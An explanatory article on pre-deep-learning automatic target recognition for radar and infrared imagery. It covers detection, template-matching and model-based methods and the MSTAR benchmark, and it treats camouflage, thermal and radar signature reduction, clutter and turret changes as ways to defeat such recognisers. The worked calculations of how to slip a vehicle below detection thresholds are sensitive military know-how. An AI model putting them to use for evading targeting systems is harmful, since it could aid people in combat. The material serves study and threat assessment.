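# Countermeasures against automatic target recognition before deep learning, and their value as threat evidence for military AI

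## How target recognition worked before deep learning

Automatic target recognition (ATR) uses computers to detect and classify military targets in sensor data. The data may come from an infrared or television camera, a laser radar, or a synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines the echoes it collects along a flight path into a detailed image. Armed forces have worked on ATR since the 1960s, partly to spare pilots and image analysts from searching large volumes of imagery and partly in the hope of building weapons that find their own targets. Countermeasures are anything an opponent does to a target, its surroundings or the sensor to make the system miss the target, misclassify it or report one that is not there. Examples include camouflage nets, decoys and radar jamming.

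A target's signature is the pattern in sensor data that distinguishes it from its surroundings, such as the few very bright points that a tank's metal corners produce in a radar image. Clutter is everything real in the data that is not a target, such as trees, buildings and ordinary cars. In *An Overview of Automatic Target Recognition* (1993), Dudgeon and Lacoss of Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attributed the difficulty of recognising targets to variation in both. A tank can be hotter or colder than the ground behind it, its shape changes with the viewing angle, its crew can turn the turret, and the background may be a meadow or a town. Dudgeon and Lacoss thought that no single method was yet satisfactory.

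The period before deep learning runs from about 1960 to the mid-2010s. *Automatic Target Recognition* (Dougherty, 2005), a study for the US Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, dates the first tools to the early 1960s at the latest. These were optical and electronic correlators, which lined up two images or located a small image inside a larger one. *Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (El-Darymli, Gill and colleagues, 2016) traces the term "automatic target recognition" to an American programme of the early 1980s for night attack by low-flying aircraft. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a change during the 2010s from features that experts designed by hand to features that deep networks learn from images. The period ends with that change rather than with the first use of neural networks, since Dudgeon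 and Lacoss already counted small neural networks among the standard approaches in 1993. They described the obstacle as performing well over the whole range of signatures and backgrounds with limited training data.

### One radar image, from pixels to a label

Targets are rare and images are large, so designers run a quick test on the whole image, then use more computation on the few regions that pass. According to Masarik (2022), this structure of detecting, characterising and classifying underlies all ATR algorithms. Lincoln Laboratory published an unusually complete account of one such system, which lets readers follow an image through it.

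The image comes from an aircraft radar about 7 km away that resolves details one foot across. In one of the laboratory's pictures of a golf course the flagpole on the green is visible. As Novak, Owirka and Netishen (1993), in *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System*, explain, the system first looks for bright spots in a coarser, one-metre version of the image. It uses a constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detector, which flags pixels that stand out from the local background by a set margin:

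$$\frac{X_t - \hat{\mu}_c}{\hat{\sigma}_c} > K$$

Here $X_t$ is the brightness of the cell under test, $\hat{\mu}_c$ and $\hat{\sigma}_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of 80 cells that form a hollow square around it, and $K$ is the threshold. A gap between the cell and the square, the guard area, keeps the target's own bright pixels out of the background estimate. If the square has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and $K$ is 3.5, the cell must exceed 17 to be detected. If another vehicle covers part of the square and raises the mean to 12 and the standard deviation to 4, the cell must exceed 26, so a target with a brightness of 20 that would have been detected before is missed. *An Improved Method for Detection of Stationary Targets* (Weatherwax, 2005) proposed a different detector because the Lincoln detector worked very well with well-separated targets or mild clutter but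 left room for improvement with densely spaced targets or severe clutter.

The rule is a practical form of the Neyman–Pearson criterion, under which a designer sets an acceptable chance of a false alarm and then detects as many targets as possible within that limit. If clutter brightness followed a bell curve, a threshold of 3.5 would let through about 2.3 clutter cells in every 10,000 on any terrain. High-resolution radar clutter usually does not follow a bell curve, so the false alarm rate is not really constant. Novak and his co-authors acknowledged this but still found the detector effective.

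The system groups neighbouring bright cells and cuts out a patch 120 feet square around each group, at full resolution. The next stage, discrimination, throws out natural objects. A target-sized rectangle slides and turns over the patch until it encloses the most energy, which gives the object's position and orientation. The program then measures texture: how much the brightness fluctuates, how the brightest points lie in space, and what fraction of the total power the brightest 5% of them hold. A vehicle concentrates its power in a few points, while a bush spreads it out. With the $n$ measurements in a vector $X$, the discriminator computes a distance from the typical target,

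$$d(X) = \frac{1}{n}(X-M)^T\,\hat{\Sigma}^{-1}(X-M),$$

where $M$ and $\hat{\Sigma}$ are the mean and covariance of the same measurements on training images of targets. It rejects anything too far away. Buildings and bridges mostly survive.

Classification has to reject those and name the rest. The method here is template matching, which classifies an image by its distance from stored example images of each target. The laboratory averaged images over 5° of viewing angle, which gave 72 templates for a full circle around each vehicle. A later version of the system, which Novak, Halversen and colleagues, in *Effects of Polarization and Resolution on the Performance*, described in 1995, scores each template by its mean squared error,

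$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(R_i - T_i)^2,$$

where $R_i$ and $T_i$ are corresponding pixels of the template and the test image, and $N$ is the number of pixels in the template's window. Before the comparison the program subtracts the average clutter level from both images. It also shifts the template slightly in each direction in case the patch is off-centre. The lowest error wins, unless even the lowest is above a set limit, in which case the object counts as clutter.

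The 1993 version used a correlation score in its classifier for the same purpose. It was tested on 5 km² of terrain, 177 images of uncovered vehicles and 162 images of vehicles under radar camouflage.

| After this stage | False alarms per km² | Uncovered targets still detected | Camouflaged targets still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 30 | 100% | 82% |
| Discrimination | 3 | 100% | 75% |
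| Classification | 0.3 | 100% | 70% |

The perfect column means little, because Novak and colleagues trained the system on the uncovered vehicles and set the thresholds so that none of them would fail. The last false alarm figure is also uncertain, since 0.3 per km² over 5 km² is only one or two objects. The camouflage column is a fairer test, because the system had not trained on any covered vehicles. Of the 30 percentage points lost to camouflage, 18 were lost at the first stage, presumably because covered vehicles no longer stood out enough from the ground. The classifier gave the right type to 85% of the camouflaged vehicles that got through. The results also depended heavily on combining images from three polarisations, meaning different orientations of the transmitted and received waves. With only one polarisation, and thresholds set for the same false alarm density, the system kept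 24% of the camouflaged targets.

### Likelihoods and models

Template matching needs no theory of how images vary. Statistical ATR, recognition from measured features or probability models of targets and background, starts from such a theory. Its central idea is the likelihood ratio:

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{target})}{p(x \mid \text{clutter})}$$

The recogniser computes how probable the observed data $x$ would be if a target had produced them, divides that by how probable they would be if clutter had, and declares a target when the ratio exceeds a threshold. When both distributions are fully known, no other test detects more targets at the same false alarm probability. In practice the vehicle's type and heading are unknown, so the generalised likelihood ratio test tries every combination and keeps the one that makes the data most probable. El-Darymli and colleagues describe a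 SAR recogniser of this kind, which stores variances estimated from example images of each target at each viewing angle. If no combination scores above the threshold, the recogniser declares the object a confuser, meaning a real object that resembles a target but is not one.

Template matching and likelihood methods can choose the same target. If each pixel differs from the template by independent, normally distributed errors of equal variance, the log-likelihood falls in proportion to the mean squared error, so the best-matching template is also the most probable target. The methods can differ when some pixels vary more than others, because a probability model can give those pixels less weight. O'Sullivan and De Vore's *Performance-complexity tradeoffs for several approaches to ATR from SAR images* compares a likelihood method with two mean-squared-error classifiers on the same data, measuring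 how well each recognized targets relative to the size of its database.

Every method that works from stored examples has the weakness that it needs a large database. With 72 viewing angles, three angles of the radar above the horizon and ten turret positions, the library for a single vehicle reaches 2,160 images, and variations such as open hatches or added fuel drums would enlarge it further. Model-based ATR avoids this by predicting how a hypothesised target should look. The recogniser extracts some features from the image and uses them to guess a type and pose, such as a tank facing north-east with its turret turned left. It then uses a stored geometric model of the tank to predict the features that the sensor would detect, and scores the prediction against the features it extracted. It changes the guess and repeats the process until it has searched the plausible hypotheses, then accepts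 the best match if it is good enough.

For radar, the predicted features are often scattering centres, the points such as corners and flat plates that return most of the energy. *Machine Intelligence Technology for Automatic Target Recognition* (Verly, Delanoy and Dudgeon, 1989) describes an early system that instead used laser radar to recognise tanks, howitzers and armoured personnel carriers about 700 m away. The sensor measured distance only to within about 6 m, so a whole vehicle usually fell into one or two distance steps, and the program had to rely mostly on the silhouette. One half of the system broke the outline into arcs and corners, and the other half broke the silhouette into smaller regions. Both matched the pieces to models that allowed for a turret at any angle. The developers reported good performance, but the main set of real data was 40 pairs of images, which is too few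 to measure accuracy well.

In principle, matching part by part works better than matching the whole image when a vehicle is half hidden. El-Darymli and colleagues rank the approach highest for accuracy if the target model is general enough, but they consider such models much harder to build for radar than for ordinary photographs. The approach also takes more computation.

### What each method takes for granted

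Each of these methods relies on assumptions about the target and its background, and a countermeasure makes one of those assumptions false.

| Method | Assumption about the target | Assumption about the background | Ways to break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAR detection | It is brighter than its surroundings | Nearby cells are a fair sample of it and hold no other bright object | Dim the target; put it close to other bright objects |
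| Template matching | It resembles a stored image at some angle | It adds little inside the template's window | Cover or alter the target; build a decoy that fits the template |
| Statistical ATR | Its measurements follow the distribution in the training data | It has the same statistics as the training terrain | Change the target's appearance; move to unfamiliar terrain |
| Model-based ATR | Its parts are visible and reflect as the model predicts | It neither hides those parts nor imitates them | Hide parts of the target; add reflections that the model lacks |

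All four also assume that the image is a record of the scene. Jamming undermines this assumption by sending energy into the sensor to hide targets or create false ones.

Developers knew about these assumptions. Dudgeon and Lacoss called the statistical approach "seductive" because it offers a firm theoretical foundation, but said it had had only limited success in ATR because valid models of targets and clutter are difficult to develop. The assumptions in the table reflect natural conditions and modeling convenience. An opponent who reads the same journals can look for the assumption that is easiest to violate, and the test data seldom include such attempts.

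### Counting hits and false alarms

The detection probability, $P_d$, is the chance that the system declares a real target to be a target. False alarms are measured in two ways that are easy to confuse. Engineers count them per square kilometre for open terrain, but for distinct objects such as civilian trucks they use $P_f$, the chance that the system declares a given non-target to be a target. Lowering the threshold raises detections and false alarms together, and the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots one against the other. Dougherty warned that a detection probability or a false alarm rate is meaningless without the other. According to him, countermeasures lower the whole curve, so the system produces more false alarms at the same detection probability.

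Neither number answers the question a commander would ask, which is how many of the reported targets are real. That depends on what is out there. With $N_t$ targets and $N_c$ non-targets in the area, the share of declarations that are real targets is

$$\frac{N_t P_d}{N_t P_d + N_c P_f}.$$

Dougherty's study gives realistic values from tests that outside evaluators ran on data the developers had not seen. On radar images with 0.3 m resolution, the algorithms of the time detected 90% of targets at about one clutter false alarm per square kilometre, but they also declared half of the non-target vehicles to be targets. In an area with 20 tanks and 200 other vehicles, such a system would report 18 tanks and 100 of the others, so about 15% of its reports would be correct. At a stricter setting, where the study gives a detection probability of 50% and a $P_f$ of 10%, it would report 10 tanks and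 20 others. A third of its reports would then be correct, but it would miss half the tanks.

The formula also shows two ways to defeat a recogniser. Concealment lowers $P_d$. Decoys raise $N_c$ and are designed to have a high $P_f$, so they can make the reports worthless even if the system still detects every real target. The 2005 study described the $P_f$ of 0.5 as troubling even without an enemy, and noted that it rose to 0.9 when the non-targets were vehicles of target size. Clutter alone could overwhelm the analysts. In one of the study's calculations, a search aircraft covers 4,000 km² an hour, so one false alarm per square kilometre would produce a false report every 0.9 seconds.

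### What armed forces fielded, and the data they left

Such numbers help to explain why so few of these systems entered service. The best-known systems that did enter service recognise places. Terrain contour matching (TERCOM), which dates from the mid-1960s, compares the heights that a cruise missile's radar altimeter measures along its path with stored terrain profiles, and corrects the missile's navigation when they match. The US Air Force first fielded it in an air-launched cruise missile in the 1980s. The Scene Matching Area Correlator, from the late 1960s, does a similar job with images, and its digital successor, DSMAC, went into the Tomahawk cruise missile, also in the 1980s. The arithmetic resembles template matching, because the system slides the reference over the measurement and takes the position where the two agree best. The task is far easier because the missile's position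 is already roughly known, and hills do not move and are not concealed.

Dougherty's short list for vehicles consists of the radar of the Longbow Apache attack helicopter, whose recognition system took more than ten years to develop, and several techniques for identifying aircraft in the air. All these systems had narrow tasks and were improved repeatedly. The study judged ATR unready for autonomous weapon release, though good enough to guide a weapon in its last moments to a target that a person had already chosen. For wide searches, ATR could realistically serve as an aid to human analysts. *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* (Novak, Owirka and colleagues, 1997) describes a prototype that would let two analysts and a supervisor report on new radar images within five minutes, instead of seven analysts and a supervisor taking about thirty.

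That prototype was tested on data from the Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition programme (MSTAR), which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA ran with the US Air Force's research laboratory in the 1990s. In the autumn of 1995 an airborne radar imaged rows of military vehicles at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama from every side. In the 1997 tests, accuracy depended heavily on resolution. The classifier was trained on ten vehicles and tested on eight others, including two trucks that it should have labelled unknown. At 0.3 m resolution it got 93.9% right and mistook the trucks for targets 12% of the time. At 1 m resolution those figures were 45.4% and 61%.

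The public part of the MSTAR data became the field's standard benchmark. Most researchers use ten vehicle types, train on images that the radar took from 17° above the horizon and test on images from 15°, which is nearly the same view. A separate set of tests, called extended operating conditions, changes the angle, the vehicle's configuration or how much of it is visible, and algorithms usually perform worse on these. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) lists further defects. The most serious is that the backgrounds correlate so strongly with the vehicles that an algorithm can score well on images without the vehicle. Researchers have also used more than 17 versions of the standard test and more than 33 of the extended one, which makes many published scores hard to compare. Zhou and colleagues consider the benchmark close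 to saturation, but researchers still use it. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) builds on it three decades after the radar flights.

This record helps in judging threats to today's military AI. Deep networks have replaced hand-made features, but they still receive images from radars and cameras that an opponent can dazzle or deceive, and opponents still have nets, dummies and transmitters. Current research on attacking AI, and the catalogs of such attacks, developed largely around digital inputs and access to a model. The older work offers measurements of real vehicles in front of real sensors, such as the fall from 100% to 70% under camouflage at Lincoln Laboratory. However, those measurements mostly come from the people who built the systems, who tested a few vehicles at one or two sites. A net that defeats a brightness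 threshold may also do less to a network that uses shadows and shape as well. How well each result applies to a modern system depends on whether that system still relies on the assumption that the countermeasure violated.

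## Reducing and disguising a target's signature

The oldest countermeasures change only the target. Signature management, which reduces or alters what a target emits or reflects, includes ordinary camouflage paint as well as radar absorbers and cooled exhausts. Its usual aim is to lower the contrast between a target and the ground around it, because detection depends on contrast. The target does not have to disappear. Schilling, Farrar and colleagues (1989), in *Guide to Camouflage for Developers*, which the US Army commissioned for its equipment designers, wrote the chance that an enemy destroys a vehicle as a product:

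$$P_{kill} = P_a \times P_{dil} \times P_{lgd} \times P_{k|h}$$

Here $P_a$ is the chance that enemy forces are active nearby, $P_{dil}$ the chance that they detect, identify and locate the vehicle, $P_{lgd}$ the chance that a weapon launches, guides itself and detonates correctly, and $P_{k|h}$ the chance that a hit destroys the vehicle. Camouflage lowers $P_{dil}$, and halving $P_{dil}$ halves the expected losses, even though the enemy still finds many vehicles.

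The way to lower a target's contrast depends on the sensor. A television camera records reflected light, a thermal camera records mostly the heat that objects emit, and a radar records the echo of its own radio waves. According to the U.S. Army field manual *Camouflage, Concealment, and Decoys* (1999), very few available materials protect a target in all these bands.

### Paint and pattern

Paint makes a vehicle harder to detect by bringing its brightness close to that of its background. In an example from Schilling and colleagues, an observer can see a white tank against green foliage from several miles away. Dark paint shortens that distance, and a pattern shortens it further. At close enough range, no surface treatment helps, because the tank's bulk and shadows remain obvious.

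A disruptive pattern also interferes with recognition. Patches that match the ground merge parts of the hull with it, and the borders between patches add edges that do not follow the vehicle's shape. A program that tries to separate the vehicle from the scene may then recover the wrong outline. The effect varies with distance because all colours merge into one tone at very long range. Schilling and colleagues therefore favoured small patches that combine into larger ones as the observer moves away.

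Vegetation is harder to match in the near infrared, just beyond visible red light, than in visible colour. Chlorophyll gives living leaves a characteristic reflectance in the near infrared, so a paint can look leaf-green to the eye and still differ from leaves in a near-infrared image. The fabric of the standard US Army net imitates the chlorophyll response, while ordinary sheets and tarpaulins usually do not. The survey *Camouflaged Object Detection and Tracking* (2020) describes an experiment in which Guilan and Shunqing used spectral pattern recognition to separate coloured camouflage from green vegetation. The method did poorly on other backgrounds.

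Paint has little effect on radar. A coat is a fraction of a millimetre thick, and a radar wave 3 cm long passes through it to the metal beneath. A thermal camera may not show the painted pattern either, if all the colours have the same temperature and emit heat equally well.

### Heat

The heat reaching a thermal camera from a surface has two parts, what the surface emits and what it reflects from its surroundings. Over all wavelengths the total is proportional to

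$$\varepsilon T^4 + (1-\varepsilon)\,T_s^4,$$

where $T$ is the surface temperature in kelvin, $T_s$ is the temperature at which the surroundings appear to radiate, and $\varepsilon$ is the emissivity, a number from 0 to 1 for how well the surface emits. A designer can therefore cool the surface or lower its emissivity.

Lowering a vehicle's emissivity disguises its heat only in some weather. For example, a vehicle roof at 300 K (27 °C) with an emissivity near 1 appears 10 degrees warmer than ground at 290 K. Under a clear sky that radiates like a surface at 250 K, a roof with an emissivity of 0.75 matches the ground, because it reflects enough of the cold sky to offset its own warmth. Under low cloud at 285 K, the low-emissivity roof appears more than 6 degrees warmer than the ground. Schilling and colleagues described coatings that emit poorly in the two bands thermal sensors use, 3–5 and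 8–14 micrometres, and well in other bands, so that the vehicle can still shed heat. They considered these coatings limited and costly.

Cooling is more dependable. Designers can mix cool air into the exhaust, shield hot surfaces and insulate the engine cover. These measures dim the hot spots that an infrared detector flags and remove a cue for classification, because the positions of the engine and exhaust help distinguish one vehicle from another. Insulation mostly delays the warming of the outer surface, so it works best for engines that run for short periods.

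The US Army's thermal limits for its M1 tank show what designers thought they could achieve. The 1983 test specification allowed the exhaust outlet to be up to 20 °C warmer than its surroundings, the air grilles up to 8 °C, and the engine compartment and tracks up to 5 °C. Thermal cameras can detect differences of well under 1 °C, so a tank that met these limits would still have been visible at moderate range.

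A newer approach changes the vehicle's thermal pattern on demand. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (White, 2022) describes ADAPTIV, a set of armour panels that BAE Systems Hägglunds introduced in 2011. Each panel heats or cools separately, so the vehicle can match its background or display a false pattern. The article gives no trial results.

### Radar nets, absorbers and shape

Metal reflects radar strongly, and its arrangement matters as much as its area. A flat plate reflects like a mirror, so it returns energy to the radar only when it faces the radar squarely. Two plates that meet at a right angle return energy over a much wider range of directions. Most of a vehicle's few very bright points come from such corners and from cavities. These points trigger the CFAR detector and are also the features that templates and scattering-centre models match.

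Shaping a vehicle to reduce its signature means designing out bright points. Schilling and colleagues advised joining plates at angles greater than 90° and screening or filling the remaining corners and cavities. This has to be done early because a finished vehicle is hard to reshape. Most ground vehicles are still not shaped this way. The PL-01, a Polish and Swedish concept tank of 2013 with smooth continuous surfaces and a squared cover over its gun, never entered full-scale development. Shaping also does not reduce a vehicle's heat signature or disguise its colour.

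Radar absorbers convert part of the incoming wave into heat. They cover selected bands, so a coating suited to one radar may be less effective against another. The U.S. Army described absorbers in 1999 as expensive and not yet widely available.

A radar-scattering net is cheaper. Stainless steel fibres in the US Army's standard net absorb part of the radar wave and scatter most of the rest in all directions, so little returns to the radar. The wave crosses the net on its way to the vehicle and again on its way back, so a net that weakens it by 5 dB per crossing weakens the vehicle's echo by 10 dB, although the net adds a diffuse echo of its own. To work, the net must cover the vehicle completely and stay at least two feet away from it.

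Manufacturers combine several of these treatments in multispectral nets. *A Multispectral Camouflage Net Evaluation Capability*, from Belgium's Royal Military Academy, describes measurements of three such nets in the visible and near infrared, in both thermal bands and at radar frequencies of 9 to 11 GHz. Such measurements characterise the material but do not show how often a person or a program would miss a vehicle under the net.

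### What a 10 dB cut achieves

Radar cross-section, $\sigma$, expresses the strength of a target's echo as an area. For a radar that uses one antenna to send and receive, the echo power is

$$P_r = \frac{P_t\,G^2\lambda^2\sigma}{(4\pi)^3R^4},$$

where $P_t$ is the transmitted power, $G$ the antenna gain, $\lambda$ the wavelength and $R$ the distance. If the radar needs a fixed minimum echo to detect anything, its maximum range is proportional to $\sigma^{1/4}$. Cutting the cross-section by 10 dB, to a tenth, leaves $0.1^{1/4}$, or about 56%, of the range. Halving the range takes a cut of 12 dB.

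This relation suits a target in empty sky, where the radar's own noise sets the limit. In a SAR image of the ground the limit is usually clutter. Moving closer strengthens the echoes of target and ground together, so what matters is their ratio in each image cell:

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{\sigma/N}{\sigma^0 A}$$

Here $N$ is the number of cells the target covers, $A$ is the area of a cell, and $\sigma^0$ is the cross-section per square metre of ground.

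Suppose a vehicle's cross-section of 10 m² is spread evenly over 200 cells of 0.3 m by 0.3 m, so that each cell holds 0.05 m². If $\sigma^0$ is −15 dB, or 0.032, the ground in one cell contributes about 0.0028 m². The ratio of vehicle to ground is then 17.6, or 12.4 dB. If clutter brightness has a standard deviation of 3 dB, the CFAR score is 12.4 divided by 3, about 4.1, which exceeds the threshold of 3.5 in the earlier CFAR example. A 10 dB cut in the vehicle's cross-section lowers the ratio to 2.4 dB and the score to about 0.8, so the average cell falls well below the threshold. A cut of 2 dB would be enough to bring it below.

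Real vehicles are harder to hide because their echoes are uneven. If the brightest ten cells account for half of the 10 m², each starts with a score of about 7.5. The same 10 dB cut leaves them at 4.1, and the detector still flags them. A uniform reduction can therefore hide most of the vehicle without preventing detection, so covering the corners matters more than treating large flat areas.

### Trials with people and with machines

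Most published camouflage trials used people as the recognisers. *Effectiveness of the Camouflaged M60A1 Tank* (Riggs, 1976) analysed daylight trials at the US Army's Aberdeen Proving Ground, in which observers looked for a tank with either pattern paint alone or pattern paint and extra camouflage. To acquire the tank, an observer had to detect it, identify its type and side, and aim at it. When the tank was stationary and the search began about 3 km away, observers acquired it in 30 of 38 trials with paint alone and 8 of 38 with extra camouflage. When it was moving at a range of 1,500 to 2,000 m, they acquired it in 35 of 59 trials with paint alone and 24 of 59 with extra camouflage, a difference only just larger than chance would readily produce.

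Movement mattered more than camouflage. Riggs computed an acquisition rate from the share of tanks that observers acquired and the time they took. Between 1,500 and 2,000 m, the rate was 0.0024 per second for the stationary painted tank and 0.0156 for the moving tank, more than six times as high, even though the moving tank had extra camouflage.

Riggs then used the rates in a simulated battle between 5 defending and 25 attacking tanks. In the simulation, camouflage was extremely important when a tank's own gunfire did not help the enemy find it, and of very slight importance when it did. Nobody had measured how often gunfire reveals a camouflaged tank, so the trial could not settle the military value of camouflage. Data at close range were also lacking.

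In 1995, the US armed services completed the largest test in the record. Aircrews flew attacks on targets before and after camouflage, concealment and decoys were added, in desert, temperate and subarctic terrain. The US Army reported in its 1999 manual that these measures increased aiming errors and greatly reduced attacks on the correct target, especially when they included decoys. The manual gave no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

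Some trials measure only how well a material blends in. In a trial of a soldier's desert cover, twelve observers judged 74 versions at five sites, then compared the best twelve in pairs. This identifies the best colour but gives no detection range. The U.S. Army test procedure *Camouflage Performance Testing Using Observers* (2016) treats blending scores as more subjective than detection data and hard to relate to military use.

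Detection ranges from different trials are hard to compare because testers measure them in different ways. The most realistic method sends one observer at a time walking towards the target, which is slow and expensive. A faster method seats up to 24 observers in separate booths and records where each one points a sight. With this method, observers learn the terrain, which can lengthen their detection ranges, so testers randomise the order and include scenes with no target. Showing photographs on a monitor is faster still, but the resulting ranges are useful mainly for comparing one camouflage with another.

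There are fewer results for machine recognisers. The Lincoln Laboratory SAR test is one of the few to report performance losses at each stage. In that test, radar camouflage reduced performance mostly at the detection stage, probably by dimming the vehicles much more than by making them look like something else.

Visible-light images can produce the opposite pattern. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) describes a learned detector's test set, which contains 190 photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles, 93 of vehicles under foliage and 141 of vehicles under netting. Most are close-ups taken from the ground. The vehicles remain easy to see but are hard to tell apart, because six of the seven types have a barrel, turret, hull and tracks, and the camouflage covers the details that distinguish them. Whether a net defeats detection or classification therefore depends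 partly on how far away the sensor is.

### Why treated vehicles are still found

A vehicle in use keeps producing new signatures. According to the U.S. Army's manual, radar that detects motion can pick up a moving vehicle from 20 km, and a skilled operator can identify its type. Such radar uses the change in frequency that motion causes, which a net that blends in with stationary ground does not hide. Engines warm their covers, and tracks leave marks that are plainly visible from the air.

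Shadows are also hard to remove. In a desert, a vehicle's shadow can be more conspicuous than the vehicle. Radar images have shadows too, because even a perfect absorber keeps the wave from reaching the ground behind it. A vehicle 2.4 m high, seen by a radar 15° above the horizon, leaves a dark strip about 9 m long on flat ground, or 30 cells at 0.3 m resolution. A detector that flags only bright cells ignores the strip, but a recogniser that compares shadow shapes can use it.

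Cost and upkeep limit which measures armies use. Crews lose time removing nets before they can use their equipment fully, and cut branches wilt and must be replaced. For fixed sites, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Permanent Camouflage, Concealment, and Deception* (1994) sets two main constraints: the measures must not unduly raise a facility's cost or significantly interfere with its work.

Treating a target for one band can also make it conspicuous in another. Snow reflects ultraviolet light well but most white paints do not, so a vehicle painted white for winter can appear as a dark shape in an ultraviolet photograph. Special coatings that reduce heat emission can make equipment look colder than the ground at night. Bare metal emits little heat but reflects radar strongly. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) assumes that camouflage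 cannot remove reflectance, heat and polarisation cues at once, and proposes combining sensors to exploit this. The US Army advises commanders who expect such sensors to protect a unit in the band where it is most vulnerable, which requires them to know or guess which sensors the enemy is using.

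## Hiding in clutter and changing the target's appearance

An opponent without nets or special coatings can still choose where to position a vehicle and how to set its movable parts. Both choices take little effort, and crews often make them for other reasons, such as shelter or a better field of fire. They make automatic recognition harder because the stored images and geometric models that recognisers use mostly show a vehicle in the open, with its turret forward and its hatches shut.

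### Trees, walls and earth banks

Dense foliage blocks most of a radar signal with a 3 cm wavelength. *Recognizing Occluded Objects in SAR Images* (Jones and Bhanu, 2001) describes the usual case, in which a tank backs into a tree line until the radar can see only its front. The recogniser then receives a much smaller bright object, along with bright points from the treetops that are as strong as the tank's from many directions. This worsens a template match, because the mean squared error counts both the bright pixels that have vanished and those that the trees have added. The step that estimates the vehicle's heading may also fail, because half a tank plus a few treetops can put Lincoln Laboratory's target-sized rectangle at the wrong angle.

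Trees can also make the first detection harder by brightening the ring of cells that the CFAR detector uses as background. Suppose the vehicle from the earlier clutter calculation, whose average cell scored 4.1 against a threshold of 3.5, stands beside trees that fill a quarter of the ring and return 6 dB more than the ground. The ring's mean rises by 1.5 dB and its standard deviation grows from 3 dB to about 4 dB, so the average cell's score falls to 2.7, below the threshold. The vehicle's ten brightest cells would still score above 5, so a tree line alone does not hide a vehicle whose corners face the radar.

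Two effects of radar geometry extend the area that a tall object can protect. A SAR image places each echo according to its distance from the radar. The top of a tree is closer to the radar than its foot, so the top appears displaced towards the radar, an effect called layover. Behind the tree lies its shadow. On flat ground, an object of height $h$ produces

$$L_{\text{layover}} = h\tan\theta, \qquad L_{\text{shadow}} = \frac{h}{\tan\theta},$$

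where $\theta$ is the depression angle, the radar's height above the horizon as seen from the target. With the radar at 15°, a row of trees 15 m high spreads its echoes over 4 m of ground on the near side and shades 56 m on the far side. At 45° both distances are 15 m. Real tree rows have gaps, so these figures are upper limits.

An earth bank or a wall works in the same way. If a vehicle 2.4 m high stands 2 m behind a 2 m bank, the line of sight from a radar at 15° drops about 0.5 m between the top of the bank and the vehicle. The bank therefore hides the lowest 1.5 m of the vehicle, including the wheels or tracks and most of the hull. A radar at 45° sees the whole vehicle. A bank thus gives good cover only against a radar that is low on the horizon and on the opposite side of it from the vehicle. A wall also forms a corner with the ground in front of it, which can put a bright line next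 to the vehicle in the image.

A model-based recogniser rejects a half-hidden tank if it penalises every predicted part that it fails to find. Without that penalty, it accepts more objects that share only a few features with a tank.

### Parking among similar vehicles

A vehicle parked among lorries of its own size needs no cover. Dougherty found that the algorithms of 2005 mistook nine in ten non-target vehicles of similar size for targets. They also labelled each of these as a type they had trained on. If a missile launcher stands in a depot with 30 such lorries, the recogniser will report about 27 of the lorries as targets, and probably the launcher too. Only about 3% of its reports will be correct, and a searcher will learn little more from them than that the depot holds large vehicles.

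In 1993, Novak and colleagues found that the Lincoln Laboratory classifier rejected 86% of the clutter objects that reached it and labelled the other 14% as armoured personnel carriers. Dougherty thought the surest remedy was to train the recogniser on non-target vehicles as well, and reported that early experiments with 0.1 m resolution showed promise. But the training set would need to include the lorries, tractors and buses that local people drive. Dougherty also saw the weakness as a reason for caution about autonomous use near civilians or friendly forces, because the error that protects the launcher also exposes the lorries to attack.

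### Turrets, hatches and fuel drums

Turning a tank's turret moves the bright points on it and alters those that arise where the turret and hull form corners. Jones and Bhanu (2001), in *Recognizing articulated objects in SAR images*, measured this change on MSTAR images of a T-72 tank and a ZSU-23/4 anti-aircraft gun, with the turret facing forward and turned by 45°. Of the 40 strongest scattering centres in each image, an average of 16.5% stayed in exactly the same pixel and 56.5% stayed within one pixel.

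The effect had been milder in simulated images, where about 48% of the points did not move. Turret size also seemed to matter in the simulations. The American M1 tank, which has a large turret, kept about 38% of its points, while the Soviet T-80 kept more than half.

The pattern of bright points changes so quickly with viewing angle that Jones and Bhanu stored a separate model for every degree. A library that also covered every degree of turret rotation would need 360 × 360 (129,600) models for one tank.

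Smaller changes have similar effects. An open hatch can form a new corner with the flat deck, and a fuel drum or storage box can add a bright point or hide an existing one. In *Recognizing MSTAR target variants and articulations*, Bhanu and Jones (1999) used the points that survive such changes. They treated a point as the same if it stayed within about one pixel and its radar cross-section changed by no more than about 10%.

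### Matching by parts

Jones and Bhanu's method looks for evidence that a target is present and ignores what is missing. It works as follows:

1. For each vehicle and each degree of heading, the program finds the strongest scattering centres, usually 40, and records the offset between every pair in a table. Forty points give 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs.
2. It finds the 40 strongest points in a new image and looks up the offset between each pair in the table.
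3. Each stored pair with that offset, allowing for an error of one pixel, votes for its vehicle and heading. The vote counts only if both points have about the right strength and the implied shift of the whole vehicle is small.
4. The vehicle and heading with the most votes win, unless the total falls below a minimum, in which case the answer is "unknown".

The method does not rely on the vehicle's outline, centre or main axis, all of which change when a turret turns or trees cover one end. If $n$ of the 40 points remain, the correct answer receives about $n(n-1)/2$ votes. With 70% of the vehicle hidden, 12 points remain and give 66 votes. Wrong answers usually receive fewer, because accidental matches rarely agree on the same vehicle, heading and position.

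No radar images of partly hidden vehicles were publicly available, so Jones and Bhanu simulated them. In real MSTAR images, they deleted a vehicle's strongest points progressively from one side, then added the same number of points at random places to imitate whatever was covering it. With 70% of the points replaced, the recognition program picked the right vehicle out of four in 3,410 of 3,420 trials. They also tested it on a BRDM-2 scout car, which it had no model for. It rejected 237 of 243 images of the car hidden to the same degree.

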